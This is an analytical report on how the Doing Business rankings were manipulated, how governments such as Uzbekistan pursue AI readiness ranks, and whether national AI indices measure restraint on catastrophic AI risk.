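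Stricter rules mainly lengthened the wait for companies that were already slow to get permits. The predicted wait for a construction permit in a country where the legal procedure takes 601 days, compared with one where it takes 77, is 2.7 days longer for a company among the fastest quarter and 130 days longer for one among the slowest tenth. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015) explains this by distinguishing rules from deals. Where the state is too weak or unwilling to enforce strict regulations, each company gets whatever treatment it can negotiate. Builders with connections in the ministry get their permits sooner, so the official procedure applies mostly to those without them.

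The most damaging result for the ranking is that, in countries surveyed more than once, the time companies reported was as likely to rise as to fall when the Doing Business figure fell. A government could therefore improve its rank with no visible benefit to the average company.

The Doing Business figures estimated how long a company would take if it complied fully with the law, which is useful to know, especially for a newcomer without connections. But readers took the rank as a description of what companies actually face, and it was a poor guide to that even if the estimates were right.

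### How precise the ranks were

In *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings*, Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2009) accepted the Doing Business data but questioned how certain a ranking based on it could be. Their method treats each indicator as a noisy signal of one underlying quality, how friendly a country is to business. The more a country's performance varies from one indicator to another, the wider the range of plausible overall ranks.

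| Country | Rank reported by the Bank in 2007 | 95% range estimated by Høyland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 18 | 14–60 |
| Saudi Arabia | 23 | 18–74 |
| Mauritius | 27 | 21–86 |

The researchers could clearly distinguish only the best and worst performers, and found the more than 100 countries in between almost impossible to tell apart.

These ranges may exaggerate the problem. A country with simple taxes and slow courts may have indicators that disagree because it is good at one thing and bad at the other, not because of noise. But that would be a reason to publish the two scores separately rather than trust the combined rank.

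Høyland and colleagues call the pursuit of a better rank for its own sake "rank-seeking". They explain that it appeals to governments because the indicators determine the rank exactly, so a government knows what it will gain by changing a rule. The change may do little else, since the indicators are only loosely linked to real performance. Moene calls the result "political cosmetics", according to the University of Oslo's *Dubious rankings with great political significance*. The university says the Bank took the criticism seriously and asked for the group's methods.

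### How China got its rank back

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and China's support mattered. Senior Chinese officials had complained for months that the country's rank, 78th, did not reflect its reforms. In October the finished draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, because countries ranked near it had improved faster.

The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for the Bank. Its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), reconstructs what happened from emails, building access records and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

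Aides to Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president, first had the team calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data added, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took over and ruled this out for political reasons. She asked for a simulation that used only the better score of Beijing and Shanghai instead of their weighted average. That didn't work either, because the same rule would have raised other countries. A senior research director suggested publishing the real figures with an explanation.

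Instead, Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business who was advising Georgieva, worked with the managers to find individual figures that were open to some reasonable doubt and could be changed without affecting other countries. A Chinese law on secured loans met both conditions, because experts disagreed about its effect and no other country had one like it. The managers gave China more credit for that law and changed two other figures, on starting a business and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly a point, enough to move it up seven places, back to 78th.

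The research director told investigators that Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism". She also drove to a manager's home to collect a printed copy of the report and thanked the manager for helping resolve the problem.

### Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Azerbaijan

Two years later, Djankov was in charge of the department. The draft of the 2020 edition listed Jordan as the country that had improved most, with Saudi Arabia second. Djankov told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from first place. A staff member went to Jordan and confirmed its reforms, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. It added a point for the treatment of debts and shortened the estimated time to comply with a new value added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team adjusted its figure too.

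Djankov suspected that Azerbaijan's government had improperly influenced the private experts who supplied the data. The team checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but at his direction it left three of them out. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score.

The Bank corrected the ranks in December 2020, as Udayavani reported:

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
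|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The altered data raised Saudi Arabia only one place in the main table, but also made it the top improver. The country lost that title when the data were corrected, and Azerbaijan joined the ten most improved countries, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*.

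Money may have played a part in the Saudi case. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on topics that Doing Business scored, and Djankov had predicted in a speech there that the advice would bring large gains. Most of the employees interviewed raised this conflict of interest, and Machen and colleagues warn that such advisory work can look as if countries are paying for a better rank. Oxford Insights has a similar conflict when it advises governments that it also ranks.

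### Who was responsible

The investigators found no misconduct by Chinese or other government officials. China's officials complained, met the Bank's leaders and made clear that a lower ranking would displease them, and Bank staff then altered the country's data. Government pressure can therefore lead a publisher to falsify figures without an official asking it to. In Azerbaijan's case, by contrast, the only evidence that the government manipulated information was a suspicion that the team's checks largely failed to support, and the country lost six places.

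The people named dispute much of this. Kim said his aides may have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction to improve China's rank, but he thought it unlikely that they had acted on their own. Georgieva, who headed the IMF by 2021, said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role (IMF, 2021) and denied having asked Djankov to get involved. The IMF's board reviewed the case and expressed full confidence in her. It said its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role (Kurtenbach, 2021).

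Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 report. He defended the decision to leave out Azerbaijan's reforms but claimed that a manager had made it. Machen and colleagues did not believe either denial. For the 2018 report, they had an email in which he approved the changes to China's data. They also had access records that placed him in the Bank's Washington offices when he claimed to have been mostly in London.

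The evidence against Georgieva is less direct. It shows that she wanted a better result for China and was pleased to get one, but the claim that she put Djankov in charge is based largely on other managers' accounts.

### The end of the report

Staff did not speak up until June 2020, after Djankov had left the Bank. The World Bank audit *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020) reports on interviews with 15 members of the team. Nine said that managers had directly or indirectly pressed them to manipulate data, and eight said they had done it. The audit also counted 112 changes made to the last three editions after the drafts had circulated within the Bank for comment, none with documented approval from senior managers in the department.

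The Bank paused the report in 2020 and ended it in September 2021, on the same day it released WilmerHale's findings. Paul Romer, a former chief economist of the Bank, wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had been right to worry about how easily someone could manipulate the ranks. VoxEU's *The demise of Doing Business* calls the affair an example of Goodhart's law.

### B-READY: separate scores for rules and practice

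The Bank replaced Doing Business with Business Ready, or B-READY. The first edition, in 2024, covered 50 economies, and the second covered 101. The World Bank's *B-READY 2024 report* explains that the Bank gives each economy a separate score on each of three pillars and sorts economies into groups instead of publishing a single ranking.

| Pillar | What it covers | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory framework | The rules | Questionnaires to experts |
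| Public services | What the state provides to help companies comply | Questionnaires to experts |
| Operational efficiency | How easily companies comply in practice | Surveys of companies |

The third pillar uses the same Enterprise Surveys that Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett had compared with Doing Business. For the 2025 edition, the Bank used answers from about 58,000 companies, according to Caspian Post's *World Bank Reviews Tajikistan’s Business Climate*.

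Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* reports that the 101 economies score on average 10% lower for efficiency in practice than for regulation. The gap can be much wider in a single country. The Philippines is in the top quarter for its rules, around the middle for public services and in the bottom fifth for efficiency, according to Liveable Cities (2026). Averaging the three would put it near the middle and hide the long delays its companies still face.

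Scoring regulation and efficiency separately makes it less rewarding for governments to reform only what is scored. A government can still improve its regulatory score by rewriting a law, but if companies notice no difference, its efficiency score will not change and anyone can see the gap. Surveys can also produce selective information, since managers in a repressive country may hesitate to criticise officials. But influencing thousands of companies is harder than influencing a few dozen lawyers.

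The new design offers less protection against pressure on the publisher. Two of the three pillars still depend on experts' answers about laws and services, and the Bank's staff probably still have to make judgements like the one about China's law on secured loans. To address this pressure, Machen and colleagues recommended regular audits by outsiders, keeping results inside the team until the report is final, and giving researchers the underlying data so they can check the calculations.

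## How governments pursue and publicise AI rankings

Uzbekistan's national AI strategy of October 2024 aims to lift the country into the top 50 of Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index by 2030. Indonesia and Morocco once set similar official goals for their Doing Business rankings. Other governments have set looser targets for AI rankings, and several have advertised a good result without mentioning the weak scores behind it. No evidence has emerged that anyone has manipulated an AI index the way World Bank staff manipulated Doing Business, but nobody appears to have investigated an AI index as thoroughly.

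### Ranks as official targets

The President of the Republic of Uzbekistan's *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets targets for raising the country's rank from 87th to 75th in 2026, 65th in 2028 and 50th in 2030. The resolution lists these in a table with targets for the number of AI laboratories and trained specialists. It makes the minister of digital technologies, Sherzod Shermatov, personally accountable for carrying out the resolution.

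An attached action plan has a separate item on improving Uzbekistan's position in AI rankings. Under this item, two state research bodies were to bring in international experts to analyse the situation by May 2025 and send proposals to the cabinet by September.

Targets elsewhere are vaguer. According to Levy Yeyati, a 2024 Saudi strategy aims for the country to be among the "top 15 countries globally in AI". That wording doesn't specify an index, so Saudi Arabia has met the target in the Oxford Insights ranking (15th) but not in Stanford's (19th). *The Path to AI Development by 2030* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, sets a goal of being among the world's top three countries for AI in the public sector by 2030, and also names no index.

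A government that sets a target rank can miss it because the index's publisher revises its method. In July 2025 Malaysia's digital minister said that the next national AI plan would set clear targets for the country's standing in global rankings, according to The Star's *Malaysia sets sights on regional AI leadership with 2026-2030 action plan* (2025). He noted that Malaysia was 24th in the Oxford Insights index. Five months later Oxford Insights based its index on a different question, and Malaysia now ranks 38th.

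### What officials announce and what they leave out

Four governments publicised their results within weeks of the December 2025 release. The table compares the figures in their announcements, or in press reports of them, with the lowest pillar scores in Iida and colleagues' corrected data.

| Country | Scores in the announcement | Two lowest pillar scores, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 99.63% for digital government services, 92.25% for legislation | Development and diffusion (40), AI infrastructure (52) |
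| Kazakhstan | Public sector adoption (73.59) | Resilience (37), development and diffusion (40) |
| Egypt | Policy capacity (100), resilience (62.81) | Development and diffusion (48), AI infrastructure (48) |
| Uzbekistan | None | Resilience (38), development and diffusion (44) |

Neither of the Ukrainian figures in the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *+14 spots in a year* (2025) is a pillar score. They probably come from narrower components, because Ukraine scored 80 on the public sector adoption pillar and 83 on the governance pillar. The ministry also listed concrete work, including an AI assistant on its public services portal and a sandbox for testing new systems. It said it would present an AI strategy, which was still a draft the following March.

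Kazakhstan's ministry was more open about weaknesses. The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness* reports that the ministry wanted to improve the commercialisation of AI, the start-up sector and companies' access to data and finance. But the report calls public sector adoption the country's strongest category, although Kazakhstan scores 88 on policy capacity in the corrected data. It also doesn't mention Kazakhstan's lowest score, which is for resilience, the pillar on managing AI's risks and side effects. Uzbekistan also scores lowest on resilience.

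The Egyptian figures come from Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. They omit public sector adoption, the pillar closest to the minister's claim of progress in using AI to serve the public. Egypt scores 60 on that pillar, slightly above the world average of 54.

This is ordinary public relations, and every number may have been accurate when officials used it. The harm is that readers learn the rank without learning what it measures. Gov.uz's *Uzbekistan has risen 25 places in two years* (2025) presents the climb from 87th to 62nd as proof that the country's reforms are working. It doesn't mention that Oxford Insights changed the question the index is meant to answer, and its indicators, before the second of those two years.

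Some claims also continue to circulate after they are out of date. In March 2026, Kabar's *Uzbekistan ranks first in Central Asia in readiness for artificial intelligence* (2026) repeated the country's regional ranking from the 2024 edition. By then Kazakhstan was ahead, in 58th place.

### Uzbekistan's strategy, its points and its results

Uzbekistan is the best-documented case of a government pursuing an AI rank. A government booklet, Gov.uz (2025), takes the 2023 edition of the index as the starting point. Uzbekistan scored 43.79, just below the world average, and ranked eight places lower than the year before. It scored 49 for government, 57 for data and infrastructure, and only 25 for its technology sector.

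The president approved the strategy in October 2024. In the 2024 edition, Uzbekistan scored 53.45 and rose to 70th place, according to Qalampir.uz's *Uzbekistan surges in AI readiness rankings, claims top spot in Central Asia*. Tashkent Times reports that the index listed Uzbekistan among five lower-middle-income countries that had formalised their AI plans that year.

The strategy could explain the whole 9.7-point rise, but it probably explains only part of it. Chatham House, a British think tank, described the index in 2023 as having ten equally weighted indicators, one of which was whether a country had an AI strategy. On that description, publishing a first strategy could add up to 10 points. But Uzbekistan had already announced that a strategy was coming, which may have earned it partial credit in 2023, and its other scores may have changed too.

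In a message to a UN forum in Uzbekistan in June 2025, the country's president mentioned the 17-place gain and asked delegates to support a global centre for digital transformation there, according to Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan rises in global AI readiness and e-government rankings* (2025). Uzbekistan's entry in the OECD's policy database describes the same gain as international recognition of the country's AI work, though the government may have supplied that description.

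A month after the president approved the strategy, Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan ranks lowest in Central Asia in Global AI Readiness Index* (2024) reported that the IMF's index put Uzbekistan 123rd, level with Tajikistan and far behind Kazakhstan in 48th place. The strategy has no target for this less flattering index.

A year after the strategy, some of it was under way. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Aims to Enter the Top 50 Countries in Artificial Intelligence* reported more than 30 pilot projects in areas such as banking, transport and public safety, against a target of 57 AI projects by 2026. The digital ministry had also set up a specialised AI centre. But in October 2025 the president was still ordering officials to move government databases into a single data centre, and AI was not due to enter the school curriculum until the next academic year, according to Kun.uz's *President Mirziyoyev sets goal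 for Uzbekistan to join top 50 AI nations* (2025).

The action plan set later deadlines for protective rules. Officials had until December 2025 to send the cabinet draft rules on personal data in AI, and until January 2026 to send draft ethics rules. Yet Uzbekistan already scored 79.1 for governance in the 2025 edition, slightly more than Australia, Singapore or Canada.

In July 2026, a report from Shanghai International Studies University described Uzbekistan's AI rules, data, computing power and talent as still taking shape. The next month, Gov.uz's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) listed government plans to expand computing infrastructure and plans for more than 200 new AI projects.

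Uzbekistan's rank has therefore moved faster than the programme. The country beat its 2026 target in the first edition published after the strategy, and its 2028 target in the next. It could reach the 2030 target mainly through policy documents and institutions. Using the weights inferred earlier, full marks for policy capacity and Ireland's governance score would have placed it about 45th in 2025, without any new computers, skills or online services. Investment that raised its AI infrastructure score from 47 to 60, roughly Indonesia's level, would also put it in the top 50.

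### Sending evidence to publishers and working with them

A government can also try to show an index publisher everything it has done, and both Oxford Insights and the OECD accept such material. But there is no clear public example of officials whose job is to supply information to an AI index, comparable to the Indian officials who lobbied the Doing Business team. Uzbekistan's action plan comes closest, but it provides for analysis and proposals and does not mention submissions.

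According to IT Park's *Artificial intelligence readiness assessment in Uzbekistan*, Uzbek officials also sit on the steering committee for UNESCO's readiness assessment of the country. That assessment, however, does not produce a rank.

Gov.uz's *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking* (2026), a government statement published in April, says the rise came "following cooperation with Oxford Insights". The cooperation began in 2024 and included an assessment of the country's AI potential, with recommendations on using AI in public administration. Its results for 2024 to 2026 included strategic documents on AI in the public sector, ethics, procurement, data exchange and regulation.

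Rakhmonova reports in *AI capacity has increased*, written for Uzbekistan's state news agency, that Shermatov met Richard Stirling, the chief executive of Oxford Insights, to review this work. They discussed putting the results into practice as the next stage and considered opening a local office for the firm.

Oxford Insights was helping a government with the kinds of documents that earn points in the firm's own index, while the minister it dealt with was accountable for the country's rank. That is a conflict of interest, much like the World Bank's with Saudi Arabia, even if it did not affect the scores. Nothing suggests that the firm altered any data.

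Uzbekistan may have risen because its policies improved, because advisers who knew the index steered it towards documents that score well, or because the scorers were generous. The first two explanations involve no dishonesty, and the public record doesn't show which of the three applies. The government's statement doesn't say who paid for the work or whether Oxford Insights was the outside expert that the action plan called for. The firm could help settle the matter by publishing Uzbekistan's score on each indicator with the evidence for it, and saying whether anyone who worked on the project also scored the country.

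### "Invest for the index": evidence and incentive

Levy Yeyati argues that scores affect a government's reputation, funding and visibility, so governments "invest for the index" instead of for their citizens' needs. They publish glossy strategies, chase patents and open showcase institutions, but underfund less visible work, such as getting AI into use.

The incentive is real, but some of his examples are stronger evidence than others that governments act on it. The Saudi target is official, but a target alone doesn't show that any money was misdirected. He says the United Arab Emirates set up high-profile AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings. That may be true, but a government that simply wanted an AI industry would probably do much the same.

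His European and American examples are weaker. He suggests that high scores in indices such as AGILE have reinforced the EU's ambition to regulate AI for the world. But the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the first AGILE Index came out in 2024, so that index cannot explain why the EU started. The United States had a large venture capital industry long before any AI index counted venture capital towards a country's score.

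The example closest to gaming comes from Latin America. Levy Yeyati reports, on evidence he calls anecdotal, that several countries there have published AI strategies, often in English, to be more visible in indices such as Oxford Insights', even when the budgets to carry them out were negligible. A researcher could test this by comparing each strategy's publication date and language with its budget and later results.

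Chatham House wrote in 2023 that for many states, rising in the rankings "has even become a matter of policy". The passage names none of these states, so the claim is unsupported on its own. Uzbekistan's 2024 resolution supports it, but one clear case and a few less clear ones don't show that it is true of many states.

Chatham House's larger concern is that rankings encourage governments to see AI as a race. It predicts that a government that believes it is racing may skip ethical safeguards when an advantage seems urgent, or adopt them only as a step towards winning. It would prefer a focus on things that help a country use AI for the common good, such as a free press, open institutions and economic equality.

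The paper's criticism of the data is easier to check. Seven of the ten indicators it counted in the Oxford Insights index came directly from other indices. More than a dozen indicators in the Tortoise index relied on LinkedIn data, much of it self-reported. Ranking countries by academic citations can understate research from the Global South. A government that tries to raise its rank is therefore partly responding to errors in data collected by others.

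### Why publishers need governments' attention

The organisations that make AI indices have their own reasons to want governments to pay attention to them. In *Global indicators and AI policy*, Erkkilä (2023) traced the data sources of seven indices, three of them specifically about AI. He found that small organisations hoping to enter the rankings business produce the AI indices and take most of their data from older rankings of competitiveness, innovation and skills.

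He attributes the resemblance partly to new publishers' need for credibility. They have to show that their methods meet the standards of established rankings, so they borrow those rankings' concepts and data. He thinks that, as a result, rankings present AI as a contest for talent and investment and draw attention away from alternatives such as regulation and ethics. His study covers the period before GIRAI and the AGILE Index, which give governance much more weight, so this part of his argument applies less well now. It still applies to the half of the Oxford Insights score that depends on infrastructure and the AI industry.

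Official attention matters to Oxford Insights, by its own account. Iida and colleagues write that governments and bodies such as UNESCO and the G20 use the index as a benchmark, and that this recognition was an important influence on their approach to the 2025 edition. An index that ministers ignored would also bring in little consulting work. Erkkilä's study, which is about data and concepts, doesn't show that any publisher adjusted a score to please a government.

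At least one person has worked on both the firm's index and its efforts to win business. Rahim (2022) says in *Government AI Readiness 2021 Index* that he led the firm's bid writing and partnerships, and he also co-wrote the 2025 edition. The firm therefore could not easily claim a strict separation between winning business and scoring countries, though people in small consultancies often do several jobs and the overlap is not evidence of bias.

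Outside funding, such as the IDRC's support for Oxford Insights' 2019 edition, can reduce a publisher's need for government clients, but it makes the publisher depend on the funder instead.

### What a ranking can do for reformers and citizens

A ranking can also help officials argue for improvements, and the Uzbek booklet uses the index this way. It reports that 80% of the indicators for the country's technology sector are problematic and need urgent action. Officials who want money for laboratories or training can take that figure to the finance ministry, where it will probably be more persuasive than their own opinion. The strategy came with an interest-free state loan of $50 million over five years.

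Even when a government writes an AI strategy for the sake of its rank, citizens can judge it against the commitments it published. Iida and colleagues can report that Türkiye has not met its old commitments on AI because Türkiye published them. Uzbekistan's resolution sets deadlines and names the responsible bodies for dozens of tasks, including the launch of computing capacity by May 2026, so anyone can ask whether those tasks were done. Whether officials have to answer depends on the press, parliament and courts, which a strategy does not strengthen.

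It is much harder to find an AI ranking that led to a real safeguard, such as an inspectorate that stopped a harmful system. Uzbekistan's ethical principles are the closest example, because they came out of cooperation with an index publisher. But in April 2026 officials still described putting them into practice as the next stage, and the government may have wanted such principles anyway.

By contrast, Levy Yeyati writes that Brazil and Chile both invested in frameworks on AI ethics and rights, although this won them little credit in rankings that favour patents and commercial success. GIRAI does give points for such frameworks, so it is more likely to lead a parliament to pass a law that a regulator then uses. Its current edition is only months old, too recent for that to have happened.

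## Whether any measure captures restraint on catastrophic risk

The laws that count toward a country's GIRAI score mostly protect people from AI systems already in use. Preventing a catastrophe may require a government to stop a company, or itself, from building, releasing or selling a system. None of the country indices measures whether governments do this. The closest existing measure scores companies. The clearest recent case of a government holding back a frontier model would probably add nothing to that country's GIRAI score.

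### A five-part test for restraint

A country has restrained AI, and not merely adopted a policy on it, if five things are true:

1. Capability: the state or one of its companies could take the step in question, such as training or selling a certain model.
2. Limit: a rule or decision forbids, delays or restricts that step.
3. Verification: someone other than the party under the limit can check whether it complies.
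4. Penalty: a breach costs the offender something, such as a fine or the loss of a market.
5. Effect: in at least one case, the limit changed what happened.

A case from June 2026 appears to meet all five. Anthropic had built Mythos, a system that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. It then publicly released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that within days the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension, citing national security. Anthropic was able to sell the model, but an export-control directive forbade it. Customers could see whether the model was available, US export law carries criminal penalties, and the order interrupted a release that had already begun. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

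The restraint was temporary, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public in November. The department may also have cared more about keeping the model out of foreign hands than about making it safe. The test excludes motives because officials often have several and outsiders can't check them.

### Countries with nothing to restrain

A country's ban on an activity changes nothing if nobody was going to do it there. If Norway banned the training of frontier models tomorrow, probably no company would have to cancel anything, since the nine leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's index are all based in the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom.

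A Norwegian ban could stop a developer from moving there later, and it might encourage other governments to follow. It would be evidence of what Norway wants, but it wouldn't show that Norway had given anything up.

GIRAI gives countries points for AI rules whether or not they have any developers for those rules to restrain. On its trust and safety dimension, Nigeria scores 63, Kyrgyzstan 62 and Pakistan 61, all ahead of the United States on 59. Adams and colleagues count about 30 countries that have gained a framework on AI safety and security since the first edition. Of these, only China is home to a company in the Future of Life Institute's index. Nine of the ten new European countries on the list are there because of the EU AI Act.

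It makes sense to build a global index this way because, as Opp points out in his foreword, most governments deal with AI mainly as adopters, through the systems they buy for schools, clinics and welfare offices. An index built around frontier developers would contain little information on about 130 of GIRAI's 135 countries. But a high trust and safety score is not evidence about catastrophic risk.

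### Three points out of 100 for AI safety

The weight of AI safety in GIRAI follows from the scoring rules that Adeleke and colleagues set out. Trust and safety is one of five equal dimensions. Policy has 60% of the weight within it, and safety and security is one of four policy topics:

1/5 × 60% × 1/4 = 3%

A country with full marks on safety and security therefore gains 3 points out of 100, before any penalty for misuse. AI literacy is worth 4 points, because its dimension has only three policy topics. If Norway had no policy on AI safety, its score would drop to 72.3 at worst, and it would still rank second.

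Military AI could lead to a catastrophe, but a defence exemption on this topic lowers a country's overall score by at most about 0.2 points.

Full marks may not require any rule on frontier AI either. Adeleke and colleagues, comparing editions, match today's safety and security indicator with the first edition's "safety, accuracy and reliability" indicator. The guide to that earlier indicator, *Safety Accuracy and Reliability Thematic Area Narrative* (Adams and Stone, 2025), describes AI safety as mainly technical solutions that make systems work safely and reliably. It defines accuracy as correcting bad data so that results are right, and reliability as consistent, repeatable results over a set period.

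Their model example of a framework is a set of 2021 Japanese guidelines on assessing the reliability of AI in industrial plants. This is a real safety problem, since a faulty AI system in a refinery can kill people. But the guide doesn't mention frontier models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control, and a government gets no credit under it for keeping a system off the market. The new indicator adds "security" to the name, but Adeleke and colleagues link it to a UNESCO principle about preventing technical failures and vulnerabilities, which suggests the emphasis has not changed much.

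Adams and colleagues also think governments define AI safety too narrowly, but they want more attention to surveillance, misinformation, violence and discrimination, and don't include catastrophic risk in that list.

GIRAI comes closest to measuring restraint with its penalty for government misuse of AI. Adeleke and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that a government's responsibilities include refraining from harmful uses of AI. It reduces China's score by 10% and the United States' by 7%. The penalty covers AI weapons, but not what private companies build. It also doesn't distinguish governments that decided not to build such weapons from those that could not.

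### The other country indices

The main report for the Oxford Insights index doesn't list the indicators, so we can only estimate an upper limit on the weight given to restraint on catastrophic risk. The resilience pillar, which covers security risks along with AI's social, economic and environmental effects, has an inferred weight of 10%. If security made up half of the pillar, it would be worth 5% of the total score. The two economic pillars, which reward computing power and a strong AI industry, are together worth ten times as much. A government that limited its largest developers could easily lose more points on those two pillars than it gained for resilience.

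The table compares what the main country indices record with the five parts of the test.

| Index | Capability | Limit | Verification | Penalty | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIRAI | Not recorded | Laws, strategies and guidelines | Oversight bodies, counted like any other programme | Whether a rule is binding | Not recorded |
| Oxford Insights | Earns points | Principles and compliance rules | Safety institutes, to some extent | Not recorded | Not recorded |
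| CAIDP | Not recorded | Endorsements and national policies | Whether there is an independent AI agency | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | Only through company grades | Laws and frameworks | Safety institutes | Not recorded | Not recorded |

### The nearest measure grades companies

For existential risk, the *Global Index for AI Safety* uses company grades from an early edition of the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and existential safety. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from published documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies completed.

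Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Based in | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
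| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (American parent) | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

No company scores above a D+ for existential safety, although the highest grade given in the report's text is C-. The domain has four indicators: a company's strategy for extreme risks, its controls on AI used internally, its own safety research, and its support for outside researchers. None of them directly records whether a company has ever held back a model.

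The reviewers did notice that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already found that some companies weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that most lacked independent oversight of safety decisions. It concluded that outsiders have little basis for judging whether current practices are adequate.

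This index has the same problem. The institute says that it can't independently verify what companies report, and that they rarely disclose how much they spend protecting their models from theft. It openly aims to put reputational pressure on companies. It also campaigns on AI risk. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

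One of the seven experts is Yi Zeng, who leads the team behind the *Global Index for AI Safety*. If a new edition of that country index used the latest company grades, it would include grades that Zeng may have helped set.

### Why company grades don't add up to a country score

The obvious way to get a country measure from this index is to combine the scores of each country's companies. The table shows the results of doing this in four ways, with Google DeepMind counted as American because its parent company is.

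| Country | Sum | Average | Best company | Worst company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (5 companies) | 8.92 | 1.78 | 2.66 | 0.65 |
| China (3) | 2.22 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| France (1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The countries rank in the same order however company scores are combined, but the American lead over China ranges from 6.7 points to less than 0.2. A country's sum rises with each developer it has, even a careless one. If xAI closed, the American sum would fall by 0.65, while the average would rise to 2.07. For catastrophic risk, the worst company may matter most, because one badly controlled system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The United States and China are nearly level on that measure.

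More basically, the grades don't separate what a company chose to do from what its government required. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment, not their own safety leadership. Much of Anthropic's grade comes from voluntary work, such as publishing how its models should behave. Adding up the scores by country would therefore credit the American government for things it never required.

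### Limits on frontier AI in December 2026

Governments do limit frontier AI in a few ways, and several more limits are pending.

| Measure | Capability | Limit | Verification | Penalty | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US orders on Fable 5 and Sol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interrupted access |
| Chinese approval of public AI services | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delayed releases, mainly over content |
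| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No corrective order on record |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | None known |
| White House accord | Yes | Voluntary | Outside auditors due by 31 December | None | None known |
| Federal bills in Congress | Yes | Not yet law | – | – | – |

China's rules on generative AI, which date from August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after regulators had approved it. This meets every part of the test for restraint, but the reviews mainly cover politically sensitive and illegal content, and the rules exempt models that are not offered to the public. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally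 without breaking the rules.

The EU's rules address catastrophic risk more directly. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act's voluntary code lists loss of control and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons among those risks. The AI Office can now demand access to a model and fine its developer. The EU only partly meets the capability condition, since Mistral is its only company in the Future of Life Institute's index. Its rules mostly govern what American companies may sell in Europe rather than what European companies could build.

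California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in defining catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. But the law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. Each company writes its own limits and can change them if it publishes the change and gives a reason. Because companies must follow the frameworks they publish, the law may also encourage them to commit to less. The Future of Life Institute lists two similar state laws that are in force or on the way, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

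*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* finds no comprehensive US federal AI law. Six companies have agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September.

The accord falls within the evidence period for GIRAI's third edition, which runs from October 2025 to September 2027. If the rules stay the same and the researchers give the accord full marks as a non-binding strategy on safety, it would add 1.91 points to the American score before the misuse penalty, without any programmes. The EU AI Act, which is backed by large fines but exempts defence, can add at most 1.96 points to a member state's score on the same topic, about 0.05 points more than the voluntary accord.

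Three federal proposals would go further, though none has passed. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and another would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

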